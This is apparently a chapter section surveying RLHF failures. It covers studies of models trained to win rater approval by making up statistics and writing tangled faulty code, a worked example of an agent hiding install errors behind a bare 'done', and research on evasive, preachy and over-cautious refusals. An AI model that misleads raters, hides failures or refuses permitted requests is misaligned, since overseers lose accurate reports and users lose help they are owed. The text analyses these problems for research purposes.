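Neither repair requires knowing which answers are correct, which makes both easy to apply but also limits them. They train a model to express confidence when the reward model scores its answer highly. If a mistake persuades raters and the reward model also scores it highly, the model will earn extra reward for stating it with confidence.

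### Rewarding answers that look right

Tone is only one way to make a wrong answer convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF improves a model's ability to win approval more than its ability to do the task.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The researchers could measure actual correctness in both tasks because several readers without time limits had settled the answers to the questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

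Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models using PPO. For the reading questions, they tried a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, then a more general one trained on Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how evaluators worked. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Passing every official test correlated at only 0.49.

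The team then hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the arguments, and ten computer science and engineering students to judge the programs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
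| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

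Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators became less accurate, depending on the experiment, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less, which suggests that the problem comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

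### Invented statistics and tangled code

The models already made up evidence before RLHF, but evaluators sometimes found it irrelevant or nonsensical. RLHF made the invented evidence more convincing. One question asked what would happen if money went to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with invented statistics about gains to the British and Australian economies, and an evaluator cited them as proof that the answer was correct. The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, an argument might begin by defending option A and end by defending B, which evaluators noticed at once. After RLHF, arguments stuck to one option and contained subtler errors about cause and effect.

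In programming, the trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while faulty programs from before training typically failed the first. In one case, the evaluator caught the mistake in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the mistake in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model's faulty programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

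These changes don't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. The training reward depended on passing two easy tests, and tangled code didn't lower it. A program that worked on small inputs but failed on harder ones received the same reward as a correct program.

### Time, expertise and missing text

A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words and takes about fifteen minutes to read. The evaluators had three minutes, so they had to depend on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. Wen and colleagues point out that many crowdsourced ratings come from untrained users who may spend a minute on each. Their result is therefore relevant to hurried ratings, but it is weak evidence about experts who have a whole afternoon. The evaluators were competent and experienced, but the researchers did not vary their expertise or their time.

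Evaluators also judged each answer alone, without the rival answer that can expose a mistake in ordinary RLHF comparisons.

A more damaging objection is that the training set-up withheld information the models needed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the study with its published code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never received the passage, so it couldn't judge whether an argument matched it. The model in training received only the beginning, and according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can only raise its reward by arguing better for a guess. In the reruns, models learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

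Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, revised the prompts and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed at around 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, however, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the revised prompts must have removed part of the problem. They tested only the reward model trained on Arena votes and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often evaluators would approve the repaired model's mistakes.

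They report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. That is a fair reason to study such a reward model, but the original paper describes its pipeline as standard and doesn't mention the missing text. The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence that RLHF normally makes models misleading. It still shows that training with a reward model that can't see the passage can produce arguments that persuade people who have the passage but no time to read it.

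The programming experiment had similar faults. Training cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the model without these limits. The experiment's main lesson, that two easy tests are a weak substitute for correctness, does not depend on them. Where full sets of tests exist, developers who train on them, as many now do, avoid much of this problem.

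### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) sets out a theory in which raters have clear aims and enough skill but see only part of what happened. An earlier example was the robotic hand that seemed to grasp an object because the hand had moved in front of the camera.

Let s be everything that happened and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation O(s), forms a belief B about what probably happened, and judges by the average value under that belief:

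G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The sum is over all events s′ that the rater considers possible. Standard RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so given unlimited comparisons, its reward model learns G_obs instead of G. Training then favours behaviour that raters believe to be good.

For any policy, the average rated value and the average true value differ by a simple amount:

rated value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

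The policy that raters would score highest has at least as high a rated value as the policy that is really best, and its true value is no higher. Unless the two policies tie on both measures, rated value minus true value is therefore larger for the policy raters prefer, so that policy must produce more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation is called deceptive inflation, which requires no intention to deceive. Reducing underestimation is harmless in itself, but it becomes a fault, called overjustification, when the policy gives up true value to make its good work visible.

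For example, suppose a coding agent installs a program, and a rater sees only the log. A working program is worth 1 and a broken one 0. An error message tells the rater that the program is broken, while a bare "done" makes the rater 90% sure that it works. The agent can act in three ways:

- It installs the program carefully, succeeds 70% of the time, and reports either "done" or the error.
- It does the same work and adds a long log that removes all doubt, which costs the user 0.05 in reading time.
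- It rushes, succeeds 60% of the time, hides any errors and always reports "done".

| Behaviour | True value | Rated value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Long log | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden errors | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The ratings reverse the true order. Training favours hiding errors, or the long log if the agent can't hide them. A more suspicious rater only partly fixes this. If the rater learns to trust a bare "done" only 60% of the time, hidden errors score 0.60 and the plain report falls to 0.42, so the long log scores highest. The agent then stops deceiving the rater but wastes the user's time on proof.

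The same arithmetic applies to Wen and colleagues' measurements. When every answer is either right or wrong, the approval rate minus the rate of correct answers equals the share of answers that evaluators wrongly approve minus the share they wrongly reject. Approval rose while correctness barely changed, so evaluators must have wrongly approved more answers, wrongly rejected fewer, or both. The measured increase in approval of wrong answers shows that wrongful approvals account for at least part of the change.

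The theorem doesn't predict the size of either effect. It compares ideal policies, but a policy that stays close to its base model may never learn to hide an error. It also assumes the rater's beliefs are fixed, although real raters may become more suspicious after being fooled.

### Helping raters to check

One remedy in *When Your AIs Deceive You* is to include the rater's limited view in the training calculation. A developer who knows that a bare "done" hides failures can take that into account when interpreting approval of it. The paper's proof-of-concept experiments show that this can improve results. But it requires a model of what raters believe about events they did not see, and an error in that model becomes an error in the reward.

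It may be easier to change what raters do. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than those of people who rated only quality. A developer could ask raters to check facts before choosing, though this won't help with facts they can't verify. Hosking and colleagues also suggest using trained, well-paid annotators and combining several opinions carefully.

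Wen and colleagues recommend giving evaluators AI assistance, such as written critiques, suggested tests or a debate between two models, but note that researchers have seldom tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried to detect such errors automatically, using a probe of the models' internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but theirs did little better than guessing on the models from their experiment.

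## Evasive and judgmental refusals

More time and better tools help raters who know what they are looking for, but raters also need instructions that describe a good answer. Developers usually decide which requests a model should refuse, but a refusal can be curt, sympathetic or scolding. If the instructions don't specify the tone, raters judge it by their own habits.

### Harmless replies that avoid the question

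*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant on two kinds of comparison. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. Training then treated the less harmful reply as the better one.

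The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of views would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But when they reviewed the data, about 20 workers in the United States had produced roughly 80% of it. The researchers had selected workers for the quality of their conversations, not their judgments, and later found that they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

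Models trained on these comparisons often refused to discuss controversial subjects. When a user asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, one model replied, "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content". It gave much the same reply to a question about the best career path for a woman. After one objectionable message, a model could keep giving such replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) traces this behaviour to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages.

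Even careful workers could have produced data that favoured canned refusals. A canned refusal contains almost nothing harmful, while a thoughtful reply about prisons has several sentences that someone might object to. A worker looking for the more harmful reply will tend to pick the thoughtful one, and training will then favour the refusal. The task did not distinguish between avoiding harm by explaining and avoiding it by saying nothing. It also steered conversations towards bad behaviour, so the data contained few examples of a difficult conversation going well.

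### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's next method replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a model's judgments, based on a short list of written principles that the researchers called a constitution. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, often in a harmful way. The researchers then asked it to criticize each answer using one of the principles and to rewrite it. They did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing one of 16 principles at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

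In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generated two answers to each harmful request. The researchers gave both answers to a separate feedback model, along with a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the one a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probability the feedback model assigned to each answer became the training label. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these AI comparisons of harmlessness with about 135,000 human comparisons, which covered only helpfulness. They then trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

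Bai and colleagues report that the new model was "virtually never evasive". It answered the question about prisons by describing racial bias in arrests, charges, sentencing and legal defence. Crowdworkers judged it more harmless, and not much less helpful, than the model trained on human harmlessness ratings.

However, the crowdworkers in this test were now told to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one when the two were equally harmless. Evasiveness had previously been an advantage, but this instruction made it a fault. The harmlessness rating of the model trained on human ratings fell late in its training, and the researchers suspect that this was because it had become more evasive. On a separate automated measure of harm, both that model and the constitutional one kept improving. Some of the constitutional model's lead in harmlessness ratings therefore probably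 reflects its manner and not the harm it avoided.

Too much training on the written principles also made the model overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or led it to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Bai and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and thought that this helped. But when a user asked whether Asians can be trusted, a sample reply from the finished project still called the implied stereotypes "incredibly offensive" and suggested therapy if the user struggled with such issues.

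### The hotline and the rules

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves much of the tone to whoever applies it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) tried to specify the tone in detail in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They warn that raters with vague instructions may fall back on personal biases, which can make a model over-cautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments at OpenAI, some raters ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

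Replacing raters with a model does not automatically solve this problem. Anthropic's constitutional model also gave a US hotline number in a sample reply to a user who felt depressed, and none of its principles mentions where users live.

Mu and colleagues start with a policy that assigns each request one of three responses. The model should comply with safe requests, briefly refuse requests for things like criminal advice, and gently decline requests for methods of self-harm.

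First, the researchers break the policy down into 21 yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology, says the model can't comply, or criticizes the user's request or morals. For a brief refusal, the rules require the apology and the statement of inability, and treat criticism of the user as unacceptable.

Second, a grading model reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The rules also group combinations of propositions into five classes, ranging from an ideal answer to one with disallowed content, and the researchers calculate a probability for each class. Together, these make 18 to 23 probabilities, called features, depending on the type of response.

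Third, the researchers fit a weight to each feature and add the weighted sum to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature and each w its weight. To fit the weights, they had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that calls for refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with disallowed content. The rules determine how the answers rank, and fitting minimizes the average of

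max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

Suppose the reward model scores a scolding refusal 0.5 and a plain one 0.2, and the two differ only in the scolding. Without any rules, the loss for this pair is 1.3. A weight of −1.3 on "judgmental" lowers the scolding refusal's score to −0.8, one point below the plain one's, and the loss falls to zero. With so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

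Finally, the researchers train the language model to maximize the total reward. The grading model can directly penalize each answer that scolds a user, so no reward model has to infer the rule from preference pairs. The researchers needed human labels for only 518 answers, which they used to tune the grading model's instructions.

### Comparison with human safety ratings

For comparison, OpenAI trained a second model on safety ratings from people who knew the policy, had labelled similar prompts for months and worked from detailed guidelines. It trained a third model only on helpfulness data. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

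| Training data or method | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals equal weight, though a developer may consider one worse than the other. The model trained on human safety ratings refused far more of the safe requests, including one for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. But in a separate test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 99.8% of its answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rules and 69.3% for the one trained only to be helpful.

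The unnecessary refusals came from the mix of training examples as well as from raters' caution. OpenAI's first attempt with human safety ratings produced a model that refused every safe request in the test set. Mu and colleagues found that only a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal marked as bad, and that good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one across the data. The safety ratings made up just 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to make it score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand to obtain the version in the table.

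The human raters did better than the rules on style. When a request called for a brief refusal, 93.8% of medium-sized models' answers had the ideal form after training on human ratings, compared with 76.7% after training with rules. These figures came from the rule-based method's own grading model, so any bias should have favoured the rules. Experienced raters can evidently teach a model to refuse without scolding if their instructions describe the tone precisely. The instructions were at least partly at fault in the earlier cases, and improving them is an alternative to replacing the raters.

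### Who decides the tone

One could reply to Mu and colleagues that written rules only move the choice of tone from the raters to the people who write the rules and the model that applies them. The hotline example supports this reply. OpenAI's example rules for gentle refusals favour answers that provide no resources, not even web links. This stops the model from giving a US hotline number to users abroad, but it also discourages the model from giving the number to Americans, who could use it. The rules could instead have favoured giving a number that works where the user lives, or asking where that is.

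Rule writers also disagree with one another about how to refuse without scolding. Anthropic's researchers wanted the model to explain its objections to a harmful request. For the same kind of request, OpenAI's example rules required a short apology and a refusal, with nothing else, and counted any mention of a policy, law or ethical code against the answer.

The grading model adds errors of its own. The largest grading model matched human labels on 93.6% of judgments, and on 91.2% of those about judgmental language. The smallest averaged only 43.8%, worse than guessing, and smaller grading models generally led to more unnecessary refusals. A single grading model can repeat the same mistake in every answer it scores, whereas different raters' mistakes may partly cancel out. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that moving supervision from people to models could magnify the models' biases, and suggest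 using the rules together with human data.

The transfer is still an improvement in one important respect, because people can read a rule and object to it, as they can with a written rubric. Bai and colleagues make a similar case for their constitution, arguing that developers cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if these remain hidden or implicit. A rule is also quicker to change, since a corrected rule applies to every answer at once, while correcting the raters' instructions may require months of new labels.

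A readable rule can still be unrepresentative, because a few researchers at one company may have a narrower range of tastes than a large pool of raters from several countries. Rules also work only for faults that someone has already noticed and can describe. Mu and colleagues could write a rule about hotlines because somebody had noticed what the raters were choosing. "Don't criticize the user's morals" is easy to turn into a yes-or-no question, but they expect more difficulty with subjective tasks such as judging an essay.

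### Safe completions

OpenAI's idea of a good refusal soon changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training that the company used for GPT-5. On the paper's four-point helpfulness scale, a bare refusal gets the lowest score, though it was the ideal form in the 2024 rules. Three of the researchers had also worked on those rules, although they were an example for an experiment and not OpenAI's actual policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

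Yuan and colleagues focused mainly on requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. It supplied them when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, even though both versions asked for the same information. Training had taught the model to judge the user's apparent intent, so it either complied fully or refused.

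Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a courteous refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request has h = 0.9 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The model gains nothing from unsafe help and very little from a canned apology.

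The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer. Among safe answers to malicious requests, it raised the helpfulness score by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale, which ranks a refusal with safety advice above a bare one. But outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated the two about equally safe.

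Neither test specifically measured tone. The reward for helpfulness includes support for a user's "underlying well-being", and the evaluation scores general guidance on safety or well-being higher than a short refusal. A model could therefore earn credit for advice that the user didn't want and might find condescending. Refusal counts and helpfulness ratings cannot show whether GPT-5 learned to do this.

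### Counting refusals and lectures

Developers now advertise how rarely their models refuse harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 leading models on biology research prompts, notes that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific work. It also warns that refusal rates alone can rank models misleadingly. Suppose two models each receive 50 harmless and 50 dangerous prompts. One refuses only the dangerous prompts, and the other refuses 25 of each kind. Both refuse half the prompts, but only the first tells the two kinds apart. The benchmark therefore also uses Youden's J, which here is the share of dangerous prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. It is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

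Older tests, which include questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, have become less informative. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic collections of such questions are close to saturated across six models, which leaves little room to tell newer models apart. Researchers are extending the tests to other settings. *AOR-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests 12 models that accept audio.

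Measured over-refusal also depends on how researchers detect a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares a search for phrases such as "I cannot" with a safety classifier. The classifier usually found less over-refusal in fine-tuned models than the phrase search did, because a polite refusal of a harmless request is still safe content. Better tools exist. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), the best of seven automated methods agreed with human labels on 95.1% of answers to one standard test, close to the 97.9% agreement between two people.

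Even an accurate count of refusals would miss a model that lectures the user and then answers. The main refusal label in *Which Words a Model Fears* deliberately excludes warnings and disclaimers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which one of two judges checks whether the model directly refused a harmless request. That check gives no reason to penalize an answer that moralizes first. The paper's five-point scale of refusal severity does include moralizing and scolding, but it groups them in the worst category with refusing safe related requests and ending the conversation, so a score of 5 doesn't show which of these the model did.

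*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) separates these behaviours more clearly. A judge model checks summaries and translations of court texts for refusals, disclaimers, moralizing and softened explicit details. The researchers define moralizing as judgmental commentary beyond the task, but they use refusals and disclaimers as their main measures and set moralizing and softening aside. In a court translation, moralizing may matter more than refusals or disclaimers, because readers could mistake condemnation added by the translator for part of the original statement.

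## Overused words: "delve" and the goblins

Nobody foresaw that ChatGPT would overuse the word "delve" or start filling its metaphors with goblins, so developers couldn't write rules against these habits in advance, as they can for a predictable fault like scolding users. Outside researchers have had to infer the cause of the "delve" habit from the models' writing, while OpenAI traced the goblins through its own training records. Neither group found that raters liked "delve" or goblins.

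### A sudden change in scientific writing

In 2020, "delves" appeared about once per five million words in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. By early 2024, it appeared 14 times per million words, an increase of almost 6,700%. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found smaller increases for 20 other words, including "underscores", "intricate" and "realm". The pandemic explains the rise of "omicron", but no scientific development explains the rise of these words. ChatGPT also used all 21 more often than human authors did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers.

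Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, used such words to estimate how many authors had help from a language model. They studied 14 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and compared each word's frequency with its earlier trend. The excess implied that models had processed at least 10% of 2024 abstracts, and as many as 30% in some groups of papers. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives their headline figure as 13.5%.

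The calculation also works with very ordinary words. According to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), 50% of abstracts in December 2025 contained the word "these", whereas the earlier trend predicted 33%. If u is the share of abstracts that a model processed, p the share of human abstracts containing the word and m the share of processed abstracts containing it, the observed share is

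q = (1 − u) × p + u × m

Since m cannot exceed 1, u must be at least (q − p) / (1 − p), which is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. This assumes that people writing without a model would have kept to the old trend. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* warns that if people pick up the style from what they read, some of the excess comes from their own writing.

### Comparing models before and after preference training

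The rise of these words in abstracts shows that models overuse them, but not why. Juzek and Ward doubt that models simply repeat what was common in their training text. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words in the abstracts it wrote, while the word appeared less than once per million in Wikipedia and in a large collection made up mostly of news. OpenAI has not published its training data, so Juzek and Ward could only check likely sources.

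They then gave the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones to the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share the same architecture, and measured how uncertain each version was about the words. The base version was about equally uncertain about the human abstracts (1.62) and ChatGPT's (1.63). The chat version was less uncertain about ChatGPT's (0.89) than about the human ones (1.05). Something in the chat version's extra training had therefore made this style more familiar, but that training included both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the abstracts differed in more than a few words.

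In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and asked each to continue them. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's continuations and 124.9 times in Instruct's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, though the lower figure represents only one or two uses. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than humans had in the real second halves. The list includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of AI.

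It also includes "radar", because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct's text stayed on that subject. A bigger problem is that Instruct differs from Base in several ways besides preference training. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that the other steps lead to overused words. Later work on a different verbal habit, described below, found that supervised fine-tuning can contribute too.

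A word that one model overuses can also become less common in a later one. GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, used "delves" 23 times per million words, an eighth of ChatGPT-3.5's rate. But it used "underscores" 1,049 times per million words, up from 60. Juzek and Ward could not tell whether OpenAI had intervened, raters had come to dislike "delve", or their own procedure had produced the difference.

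### A test with human raters

If preference training caused the habit, raters should prefer text that contains these words. Juzek and Ward first tested this with 201 people in India, who compared abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without the 21 words. Overall, the participants showed no clear preference, but when an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the other one about 58% of the time. Some participants may already have associated the word with AI, and forcing ChatGPT to include particular words may have made the abstracts worse.

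The 2025 study used a different method. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers discarded any that contained "delve" or the other notorious words. From the rest, they chose 30 pairs of similar length and content, each with one version that had many of the words Llama Instruct overused and one that had few. They recruited 400 people from countries like those where technology companies often hire raters, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices.

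Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a preference than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although all the choices came from about 210 people judging the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported significance comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%, the result expected if the words made no difference. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, which chance could easily produce.

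Even if the preference is real, it is too small to explain Llama's habit by itself. A preference of 52.4% to 47.6% multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of answer by about 1.1^β. Making "underscore" 29 times as common would require a β of about 35, even if that one word accounted for the whole preference for a version containing many such words. The reward model might have exaggerated the raters' preference, as other reward models did with jargon, or another stage of training might have caused much of the increase.

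The results also suggest that raters' tastes change. When the version with more of these words contained "nuanced", participants chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after seeing the data, and suspect that participants had come to recognize "nuanced" as a sign of AI. If so, people recruited today can't reproduce the choices of raters who had never seen ChatGPT's prose. The 2025 experiment also provides no evidence that anyone preferred "delve", because the researchers removed that word from it.

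### The Nigerian English hypothesis

In April 2024, Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that ChatGPT had learned "delve" from low-paid workers in Africa who rated its answers. He wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. If raters favoured the vocabulary of their own dialect, the reward model could have learned to favour it too.

Corpus evidence does not support Hern's claim. Juzek and Ward looked up their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which collects writing and speech from many countries, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) also concludes that corpus data contradict the claim. It adds that calling African English "AI-ese" makes its speakers' ordinary language seem legitimate only when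 it doesn't resemble a machine's. However, the International Corpus of English has only about a million words for most varieties. A word as rare as "delves" might appear once or not at all in a sample that small, so researchers could miss a moderate difference between countries.

The preference experiment can't settle the question either, since it included no raters from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward mention other possible causes. The raters' age may matter, since many are young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Or hurried raters anywhere may treat a scholarly-sounding word as a sign of good writing because checking the content takes longer. Giving the same pairs to people of different ages and countries, with and without time pressure, would help separate these explanations. The Nigerian origin of "delve" is still a hypothesis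 without direct evidence, and little is public about who rated ChatGPT's answers.

### "Not X but Y" and "rather than"

Newer models have a different habit, contrasting what something is with what it isn't. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted these contrasts in research papers on language technology. From 2019 to 2026, "rather than" rose more than sevenfold, from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per thousand words. "X, not Y" became four times as common, while "not X but Y" rose only modestly. The researchers also asked OpenAI models to write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Given abstracts from 2019, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per thousand words, and the much newer GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times.

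Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public sets of preference data to see whether raters might be responsible. They estimated how much a construction changed the odds that a judge chose an answer containing it, after adjusting for length. An odds ratio above 1 means the judges favoured the construction.

| Preference data | Judge | "rather than" | "not X but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
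| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The human raters favoured "rather than" more than the AI judges did. Odds of 1.24 correspond to a preference of about 55:45. But the raters may have chosen answers containing the phrase because those answers were more careful.

The researchers therefore scored 424 sentences from research papers with four reward models of one family, with and without the "rather than" clause. The sentence with the clause scored higher in 76–89% of cases, mainly because it was longer. It still scored higher in 67–71% of cases when compared with a version that had a neutral clause of the same length instead.

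A stronger test follows one model through its training, and it shows no link to preference training. Tülu 3, an open model, has versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When writing papers from 2026 abstracts, these versions used "rather than" 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21 times per thousand words, respectively. With 2019 abstracts, all three rarely used the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the habit comes from the preference data and objectives of commercial companies, which they couldn't examine. Because Tülu 3 never acquired the habit, its results show only that preference training doesn't always produce it.

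Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found that supervised fine-tuning and preference training both tended to make open models use the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" more often. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did in a reference sample, though the people had answered different prompts. Of 307 uses by the models, 1.3% were wrong and 52.8% were correct but unnecessary. In 24.1% nothing in the context had suggested X, and in 28.0% the correction was redundant, for example because the answer had already ruled X out.

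Peng and colleagues also reversed the order to "Y, not X", which keeps the content. Where the construction was unnecessary, three of five reward models preferred the original order in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth favoured the reversed order. Reward models can therefore favour the phrasing itself, but this result doesn't show whether they learned that preference from people.

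Preference pairs may also fail to capture how annoying a phrase becomes with repetition. Two of the researchers on Zamaraeva's study judged individual uses of "rather than" from 2026 papers. One found only 11.5% of them annoying and the other 8.3%, and they rarely agreed on which. But the average paper contained eight uses, so each researcher would find at least one annoying use in roughly half the papers. A rater who compares two short answers sees the phrase only once or twice and may take it for precision.

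### OpenAI's goblins

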